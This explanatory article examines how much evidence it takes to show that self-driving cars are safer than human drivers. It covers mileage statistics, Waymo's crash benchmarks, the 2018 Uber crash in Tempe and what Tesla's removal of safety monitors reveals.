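A company's cars might pass every test of average crash rate and still put children at greater risk. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that self-driving cars must do less harm overall than human drivers, but that this is not enough. They add five criteria. The car must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would be negligent in a human. Its maker must follow the industry's safety standards, satisfy regulators about specific dangerous features, and address concerns about ethics and fairness.

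They ask the reader to imagine that road deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman later offered a starker version, in which American road deaths drop from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but argues that an average alone could not rule it out.

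One could object that refusing a car that would save 30,000 lives does not protect people. Koopman responds by setting a threshold for each concern and requiring a car to meet all of them, so that a good result on one cannot compensate for failing another. Once a car has met them all, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. This seems the right way to organise a safety case, and it explains why children need their own branch. But it leaves open how high each threshold should be, and if the thresholds are too strict, people will die in ordinary crashes that the delayed cars would have prevented.

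Koopman and Widen also show how comparing a car with the average can lead people to credit its automated driving for safety that comes from other features. A new car with automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, could be safer than the average car on the road even if its automated driving makes it somewhat more dangerous than when a person drives it. They call this a risk subsidy, and cite an analysis by Goodall that found an 11 percent higher crash rate among early users of one automation feature when it was switched on. Tesla's comparison with human-driven Teslas that have active safety features avoids the most obvious form of this mistake.

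### Whether outsiders can trust the argument

People who set out to show that a car is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias. Waymo accepts that the criticism may apply to its own format, so it added the columns for limitations and counterarguments. These columns help only if the writers enter objections that could defeat the claim.

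A neat safety case can also leave out a hazard. In the worked example, the estimate of 3.3 serious injuries would be the same if the engineers had forgotten children on scooters. Waymo's count of newly discovered situations gives some indication of such gaps, but the count can fall just because the team keeps looking in the same places. Koopman and Widen point to failures that affect many cars at once, such as a faulty update or a power cut that turns off traffic lights. An estimate built from unrelated conflicts would miss these failures.

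Companies also keep some of the evidence to themselves. Waymo has published its twelve criteria but not the targets a release must meet. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. That may be true of common minimum standards, but it doesn't explain why Waymo could not publish its own targets in the meantime.

A company may also write its argument to fit a launch date. In March 2023 Waymo was still developing its formal safety case, although it was already carrying passengers without a driver in Arizona and California. Waymo says an older set of safety methods guided those launches, and the formal case organises what it was already doing. It also says it sets its targets before each review and delays a release that misses them. If so, launch pressure has less influence, but a board still makes the final decision by judging twelve different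 results.

The usual answer to these worries is independent assessment. At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them are internal to the company. Audits under the new UN rules could add reviewers who would lose less from a delay.

Safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits set in advance, address the launch date more directly. The signals in the worked example are indicators of this kind, since each could show after launch that the company had been wrong. However, a company that keeps its limits private can quietly move them. The UN rules require manufacturers to report serious occurrences, which gives regulators some facts that the company did not choose. A regulator that also had the limits from before the launch could check those facts against them. Suppose the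 company also had to report conflicts, and children stepped into the road twice as often as it had assumed on every kind of street. The estimate would rise from 3.3 to 6.6 serious injuries per billion miles, and the regulator could see that the claim had failed without waiting for the injuries.

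## How much miles without a crash can prove

Waiting for the injuries could take a long time. A fleet that seriously injures 3.3 children per billion miles has about a 72 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without seriously injuring any, and a fleet twice as dangerous still has about a 52 percent chance. A regulator could not tell from one such record which fleet had produced it. A long enough clean record does distinguish a safe car from a dangerous one, and the distance needed is simple to calculate.

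### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a car crashes at random, on average *r* times per mile. The chance that it completes one mile without a crash is 1 − *r*, and the chance that it completes *n* miles is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. When *r* is small, this is almost exactly

e^(−*rn*).

If the chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is 5 percent, then *rn* is about 3, so the crash rate *r* is about 3/*n*. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper limit, the highest crash rate that is still plausible after *n* miles without a crash.

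A 95 percent upper limit means that a car whose true rate is above the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that this is radically different from a 95 percent probability that the car's true rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on what we had reason to believe about the car before the test.

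By this rule, a short crash-free record looks like weak evidence of safety. A car that completes California's 50,000 driverless test miles without a crash could still plausibly crash as often as once every 17,000 miles, while American drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles.

Unlike a test with an added hazard, the limit covers every kind of crash. But it holds only if the car and its surroundings stay the same and each mile is independent of the others. A power cut can break that independence by affecting a whole fleet at once. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that some methods don't need independence, but the simple rule does.

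### Matching human drivers on deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. For human drivers, they used the 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the distances needed for 95 percent confidence.

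| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is safer than humans, if its true rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

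The first row uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

The other rows are harder because the car does have crashes, and the company has to measure how often. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, it needs to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving.

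For the last row, Kalra and Paddock use

*n* = *λ*[(1.645 + 0.842)/(*h* − *λ*)]²,

where *h* is the human rate and *λ* the car's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of approving a car that is no safer than people to 5 percent. The 0.842 gives a car that really is 20 percent safer an 80 percent chance of passing. Without this second number the distance drops to 5 billion miles, but the safer car would then fail half the time.

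Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate than large ones. A car that is only 5 percent safer than people would need 215 billion miles, while one that cuts the death rate by 80 percent would need about 580 million. The second figure comes from an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths. The figures in the billions apply to cars that are only somewhat safer than people.

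Kalra and Paddock call their own figures optimistic, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. People fail to report many crashes and injuries, and the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that matched the drivers of 2013 might be less safe than the drivers of a later year.

Counting crashes instead of deaths reduces the miles needed, because crashes are more common. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone when a computer is driving. By his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show in a year that they crashed no more often than people do. Such a result is evidence about deaths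 only if the share of crashes that are fatal is the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers. A car that avoided many scrapes in car parks but sometimes failed to see pedestrians at night could have fewer crashes and more deaths.

### A car that always hits the child

A clean record may reveal little about how a car handles a rare hazard. Suppose that children run out in front of a car once per million miles on average, and that the car hits the child every time but otherwise drives perfectly. It still has about a 90 percent chance (e^(−0.1)) of completing 100,000 miles without hitting a child, because that is the chance that no child runs out.

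About 3 million crash-free miles would rule out this car, but a car that hits one child in ten would still have a 74 percent chance of covering that distance without hitting anybody. To show that a car hits at most one child in 100, a company has to show that the car hits fewer than one child per 100 million miles, which takes about 300 million crash-free miles.

The same rule works if we count encounters with children instead of miles. A car that has 300 encounters without a collision probably fails less than once in 100, and at this exposure it has to drive 300 million miles to have that many. A company that records every child who runs out in front of its cars could count the encounters directly, and would collect them faster on streets near schools. Staging 300 encounters on a test track would be quicker still, but runs with the same dummy and the same parked van mostly repeat one encounter.

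### What prior belief adds

An engineer who has inspected a self-driving car's braking system and seen its simulation results has some reason to trust the car apart from its mileage. Bayesian statistics can combine that trust with the road record, but this requires a probability for every possible crash rate, and an engineer can rarely justify exact values. When the record contains no crashes, an arbitrary choice of those probabilities can determine the result.

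Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a probability *θ* that the car meets an ambitious goal, a fatality rate of *ε* per mile or lower, and a floor below which no real car's rate could fall. Many sets of beliefs fit those statements. The method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the car's rate is below some limit *p*. For a clean record, this means assuming that if the car misses its goal, it is only just worse than *p*, because such a car is the hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death, confidence in the claim is at least

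*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

In their example, the limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is to be a hundred times safer. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, slightly more than double, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10 percent sure starts at 1 to 9 and has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

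Clean miles can never support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. If the assessor who started out 90 percent sure sees a single death, the miles needed for the same claim rise from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the most pessimistic reading of the assessor's belief is that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

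Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial belief on a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car when the main software fails. If that system is simple enough and does not rely on machine learning, engineers can verify it by established methods. But a person who is 90 percent sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers has already accepted most of what the miles were supposed to prove. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify beliefs this strong. The company must then justify the belief in its safety case.

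The problem is older than self-driving cars. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing could not establish the extreme reliability people wanted from software in systems such as aircraft controls. If a program may fail at most once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that someone with no useful prior belief should give a system that has run for some time without failing about an even chance of running as long again.

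If a company expands its fleet after 10 million miles without a death, this rule of thumb puts the chance of another 10 million miles without one at about one-half, and the chance of another 90 million at about one-tenth. The company may well do better, but it needs evidence other than the first 10 million miles to support that claim.

### Updates, new cities and changing traffic

All these calculations assume that the car and its setting stay the same during and after testing. After an update or a move to a new city, the old miles still count, but how much depends on how sure we are that the change didn't make the car less safe.

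Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a company needs if it has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and wants to make the same claim about a second. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in the second city, the company needs none. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs 19 million, and if 80 percent sure, about 170 million, which is more than the first city required. The same figures apply to a new software version.

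A good record in one city can leave the company worse off in another than if it had started from scratch. This happens because the assessor began with a strong belief that the car was a hundred times safer than people in the first city, but can judge the second only by comparison with the first. An assessor with equally good direct grounds for trusting the car in both cities should use them. In the model, an extremely long clean record in the first city can eventually increase the miles needed in the second, because it makes it more plausible that the car is unusually safe in the first and that its safety will not carry over.

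A steady trend in past takeovers does not show that the latest update is safe. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues fitted forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data and found them useful for planning tests. They warned against using the models to decide whether a car is safe, because a bad update can break the trend and the forecast won't reflect it until the next failure.

Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. In December 2025 Waymo issued a voluntary recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could be the cause. Waymo did not address that possibility directly, but said it tests and reviews every major update before release. A car can pass a stopped school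 bus many times without hitting a child, so a good crash record might not have revealed the fault.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone would have too few for a useful comparison. This argument was stronger when the fleet was small. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove roughly 3.5 million miles a week in its four main cities. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets, so Waymo could show that a new version was below that rate with about 14 million miles without such a crash, or four weeks of driving. Deaths are so much rarer that a company that reset the count at every update might never accumulate enough miles to make the same comparison for them.

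### What 271 million driverless miles establish

Larger fleets make long test distances practical. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover in about six weeks a distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. She called widespread deployment the true test. But a company can complete that test only after putting thousands of cars among people who did not agree to take part, so the results can't justify the first launch.

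By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Its Safety Impact page compares the crashes on those miles with a human benchmark, the rate at which people driving in the same areas have crashes of the same severity. The page counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The number of crashes and the 95 percent intervals in the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming the benchmark is exact.

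| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but it had three. The reduction in crashes has also stayed about the same as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison that found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, close to the current 82 percent.

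Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's summary of the study lists 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians. There were 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*.

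In the newest data, Waymo's improvement over human drivers still varies greatly by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and this type now accounts for nearly half of its injury crashes. For head-on collisions that set off an airbag, the figures are 9 and 13, which are too close to show a real difference.

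The benchmark predicts 93 pedestrian injury crashes, and Waymo had seven. If children ran out once per million miles, as in the invented hazard, Waymo's cars would have met about 271 of them. Even if all seven injured pedestrians had been children who ran out, and every collision caused a reported injury, the cars would have failed about once in 39 encounters, with an upper limit of about once in 19. That would rule out a car that always hits the child, but it would not establish whether the cars fail less than once in 100 encounters. The real answer depends on how often children actually run out.

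### Whether the human benchmark is fair

These results depend on the benchmark as much as on Waymo's crashes, and independent researchers have questioned that benchmark. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity centre, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that comparing this with ordinary human driving was "not apples to apples". He said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of the cars' safety.

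Waymo's benchmark partly addresses the first point. It leaves out freeways, uses crashes from the counties where the cars operate and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where they drive most. This weighting matters a great deal, since the benchmark human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Even if the benchmark everywhere were as low as in Phoenix, though, Waymo's overall injury rate would be about 66 percent below it.

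Unreported crashes also weaken the comparison. Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments aren't adjusted for underreporting, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

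Koopman also objects that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for around half of their miles in California. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, so he would expect robotaxis to do about a third as much harm to their occupants as regular taxis. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seats. Since crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain little of the overall result.

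The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo defends this as a comparison with the traffic its cars would replace, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober driver in a new car needs a different comparison. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, provides part of it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer cars do not account for the difference. A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and Waymo says those data don't exist.

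Waymo or its partners produced most of these comparisons. Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash by its number in the federal reports, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, but they have to trust the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, published in October 2026, doesn't use mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in the federal reports of all driverless companies with the mix among human drivers, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This method can't show whether the total number of crashes is lower.

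### Deaths are still too few to count

Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if no one has died. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die over that distance. By January 2026, after about 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, though Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

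Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided those miles by the two deaths and got a higher death rate than American drivers have. American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death. Two deaths are too few to show that the rate is higher. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, or from less than a sixth of the human rate to more than four times it.

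Raifman's comparison also has two faults that bias it in opposite directions. It makes Waymo look worse because the American figure counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved, while Waymo's total includes every fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit. But the American figure also covers fast rural roads and highways, where crashes are more likely to kill, which makes Waymo look better.

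Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than nine years to reach that total, although its fleet is growing.

Until then, nobody can assume that Waymo has reduced deaths by as much as serious injuries, even though its 95 percent reduction in serious crashes covers both. Waymo had only three serious crashes. If that count includes both fatal crashes, as its definition suggests, two of the three killed someone. Human drivers have far more serious-injury crashes than fatal ones. With only three crashes, Waymo's high share of deaths may be pure chance.

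## What a human backup does to the evidence

Waymo drove its 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, so no safety driver could correct a dangerous mistake before it became a crash. On supervised miles, the human prevents some crashes, so the crash rate measures the car and the human together. To predict how the car would do alone from that rate, we need to know how many crashes the human prevented.

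### Rescues and crashes

Suppose that hazards arise *λ* times per mile on average, that the car fails to handle a share *q* of them, and that the human rescues a share *h* of the failures. A failure here means a mistake that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. With the human on board, crashes happen at a rate of

*λq*(1 − *h*)

per mile and rescues at a rate of *λqh*. Without the human, crashes happen at a rate of *λq*.

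If the human prevents a fraction *h* of the crashes the car would have had alone, removing the human multiplies the crash rate by 1/(1 − *h*). Crashes double if the human prevents half of them, and increase twentyfold if the human prevents 95 percent. So the better the safety driver, the more the supervised crash rate understates how often the car would crash alone.

The table gives the expected results over ten million miles if a hazard arises once every 100,000 miles, which makes 100 hazards in all. The numbers are invented.

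| | Hazards the car fails | Failures the human rescues | Rescues | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 20% | 95% | 19 | 1 |
| Same car, distracted driver | 20% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Same car, sleeping driver | 20% | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| Better car, distracted driver | 2% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

When the attentive driver becomes distracted, the number of rescues falls by nearly half and the number of crashes rises tenfold. A company might not notice the higher crash rate for some time, because the distracted driver still has about a 37 percent chance of completing a million miles without a crash. Meanwhile, its takeover rate would fall, and its engineers might attribute the drop to better software.

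In each row, the rescues and crashes add up to the number of times the car failed, so someone who could count both would not need to know how attentive the driver was. Replaying takeovers can show how many were rescues. In Waymo's replays, safety drivers had averted 27 of 46 contacts, which puts *h* at about 0.59. This is well below 0.95, partly because most of the actual contacts were rear-end collisions, which a safety driver can do little to prevent.

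Even a complete count is weak evidence about *q* over a short distance. The car that fails one hazard in five has an 82 percent chance of driving 100,000 miles without a rescue or a crash, compared with 98 percent for the car that fails one in fifty. By the rule of three, showing that a car fails less than once per million miles takes about 3 million miles without a rescue or a crash.

If a company reports only that its drivers never stepped in to prevent a crash, even a long record is ambiguous, because the car may have driven perfectly or the driver may have been asleep. Crashes would eventually reveal a sleeping driver, but with hazards this rare, the first crash could take months to happen.

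### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was there to prevent such collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's logs and video of the operator's face, so its report describes both the car's failure and the operator's.

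According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions with each switch, so it could not predict her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

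The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and to leave the emergency to the operator. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard after that second if the crash was no longer avoidable.

The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before impact, towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and still avoid the crash.

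About 23 minutes earlier, the same car had driven the same stretch of road on its first loop of the route. The operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough to cover a third of a mile at 45 miles per hour. Nothing happened, so anyone who saw only the takeovers and crashes would have counted that pass as evidence of the car's safety, even though the software could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing there and nobody was watching for one.

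Uber's experience seemed reassuring. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Over the previous 18 months, its test fleet had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, but the test car had hit something in only two of them. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, so the hazard was known. Until that evening, the cars and operators together had handled it without killing anyone.

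The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. Five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator was looking down 34 percent of the time. If failures had come at random moments, she would have been looking down for about a third of them. Supervisors could have learned this from the video before the crash.

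Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because it feared the two systems would interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that the test car failed more often than it had to because its designers were counting on a human. A supervised record can therefore understate the safety of a future driverless car if the developer improves its emergency braking before removing the operator. Uber made such improvements after the crash.

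### Why better automation gets less attention

The operator's conduct was extreme, but NTSB treated it as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system properly because it seldom fails. Its report cites experiments on simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People monitoring an automated system are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare, and NTSB concluded that humans "are very poor at this task".

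In the model, *h* tends to fall as *q* falls. In the last row of the earlier table, the car fails a tenth as often as it did with the attentive driver, but there are just as many crashes because the human now catches only half the failures. Rescues have fallen from 19 to 1, so the takeover rate exaggerates the car's improvement. Removing the human would increase crashes twentyfold in the attentive driver's case but only double them in the last row.

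These findings show the direction in which attention tends to change, but they don't give a value of *h* for a trained safety driver in a robotaxi. Complacency also depends on the task and on how the company manages it. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

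In 2025 somebody filmed a Tesla safety driver asleep. One video can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how little a takeover log records about the safety driver. To measure *h*, a company could stage failures on a closed track without warning its drivers, for example by having the car ignore a dummy, and count how many they caught. The test would have to come late in a long, boring shift, because drivers who have just started work and expect a test will do better than they would on the road.

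### From the front seat to a following car

Tesla's service in Austin began in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. The monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene, according to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. The monitors had an emergency stop button, and Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* says they had used it to avoid incidents.

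On 22 January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced rides with "no safety monitor in the car". This was literally true, but Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars*, cited a passenger's video and reported that the monitors were following the robotaxis in other cars. Neither Musk nor Tesla had explained what those cars were for, according to SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised*. The man who filmed the ride guessed "validation", according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, but nobody had confirmed it.

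If the people following the robotaxi could stop it immediately, the rides were still supervised, though with a worse view than from the front seat. If they could only retrieve it when it got stranded or record how it drove, the robotaxi was already driving unsupervised.

By August, the Austin service seemed to be running without supervision. Bonk (2026) reported this cautiously in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, and IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) attributes the claim to the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the fleet from outside. If the claim is right, company cars had also stopped following the taxis. However, an outsider can see that nobody is in the front of a taxi much more easily than they can establish that no company car is driving behind it.

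On 3 September Tesla said its robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) links the rapid growth to Tesla's decision to remove monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla opened public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, the same day. By 25 October the Texas register listed 463 Cybercabs, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercabs take over Austin's F1 weekend* (2026). Infobae's *En video* (2026) reports that Tesla planned to run them unsupervised in Dallas from November.

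### What an unused backup reveals

If a company keeps paying people to monitor cars that seldom need them, its own argument for safety may still depend on those people. The company has seen every rescue and near miss, and it would save a good deal of money by removing the monitors, so keeping them is evidence that it thinks the cars will sometimes need help. Hurd took this view of Tesla's following cars and expected them to stay as long as the software had limits that called for a human.

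But companies also keep humans on board because the law or an insurer requires it. Tesla's monitors in the Bay Area ride along under California's permit rules. Since Tesla runs its cars without monitors in Texas and Florida, a monitor in San Francisco is weak evidence that the software needs one, though San Francisco's streets may be harder to drive. Such requirements are a less likely explanation for the cars that followed robotaxis in Austin. Tesla was already carrying passengers there with nobody in the front, so the law evidently did not require a monitor in the car.

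Ordinary caution could explain why cars follow Tesla's robotaxis, even if Tesla thought the robotaxis were safe. Suppose a monitor costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles per hour, so monitoring costs $2 a mile. Suppose also that each death would cost the company $1 billion in lost business, and that a monitor would prevent 95 percent of deaths. The monitor then pays for itself if the car would kill more than one person per 475 million miles without one. That is about a fifth of the American death rate, so a company might sensibly keep a monitor in a car that was nearly five times safer than human drivers.

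A company may also think the car is probably safe enough but want another few hundred thousand miles before relying on that belief. The backup then reflects a gap in the evidence rather than a known fault in the car, but the company's safety argument still depends on the human for now.

The company's safety case would best distinguish these explanations. If its estimate of residual risk assumes that a human will catch some failures, the safety case depends on the human. If the estimate stays within the company's limit with *h* set to zero, the human is an extra precaution. A permit or insurance contract that requires a monitor would show that the company had an outside reason, though it might also have had its own.

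Without those documents, an outsider could start with what the backup can do. A person who cannot stop the car in time can't be credited with preventing crashes. It would also help to know whether the company decided in advance what rescue rate would allow it to remove the monitors, and whether it reached that rate before removing them. If it lowered the cars' speed or stopped driving in rain as soon as the monitors left, the monitors had probably been making up for a weakness at higher speeds or in rain.

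Removing the backup does not prove that the car is safe either. Tesla's share price rose by more than 4 percent after the announcement in January, so the company had a reason to make the announcement as early as it could.

### Tesla with and without monitors

In principle, comparing one developer's crash rates before and after it removes the monitors should show how much the monitors contributed to safety. Tesla has published or reported figures for driving with and without monitors, but the figures are hard to compare.

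Tesla reported nine crashes involving cars with monitors on board to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, between July and November 2025. Jacobs gives the distance as roughly 500,000 miles, or about one crash every 55,000 miles. A few months later, Fortune (2026) put the total at 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Electrek, which made the earlier calculation, stressed that a monitor who could intervene was present for all of those miles. Without the monitors, any crashes they prevented would have added to the total. If they prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the later rate would have been about one every 29,000 miles for the cars alone.

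These articles' comparison with human drivers is less fair, because Tesla's reports include a contact with an SUV at two miles per hour, while the human figures are one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or an estimated one every 200,000 miles including unreported crashes. But the point about rescues still holds, because a monitor lowers the count however a crash is defined.

Tesla's own safety report on its driverless cars covers 3.1 million miles from 22 January to 18 October 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises the results: no airbag deployments, no pedestrians or cyclists hit, and nobody injured in a collision where the robotaxi made the first contact. The period includes the weeks when other cars followed the robotaxis, but at least seven-eighths of the distance came after late July, when Tesla had reached only 380,000 unsupervised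 miles.

Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 collisions with an airbag deployment over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a car no safer than human drivers would have had about a 2 percent chance of having none, so the result is reasonably good evidence that the robotaxis are safer in this respect. For collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the estimate is 0.52, and a car no safer than human drivers would have had a 59 percent chance of having none, so the absence of such collisions shows almost nothing yet. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) notes that NHTSA is examining reports that the robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools. Those drives ended without a collision, so they do not change either count.

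Crashes reported to NHTSA would be more comparable to the earlier supervised figures. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, citing Electrek, puts Tesla's total at 36 reports by the September data release, up from 22 in July. If all 14 new reports came from the roughly 620,000 driverless miles that Tesla added between late July and early September, the rate would be one every 44,000 miles, slightly worse than with monitors. But the dates do not match exactly, and some of those reports may have come from cars with monitors, in which case the driverless rate was lower. The total therefore does not show whether the crash rate rose or fell when the monitors left.

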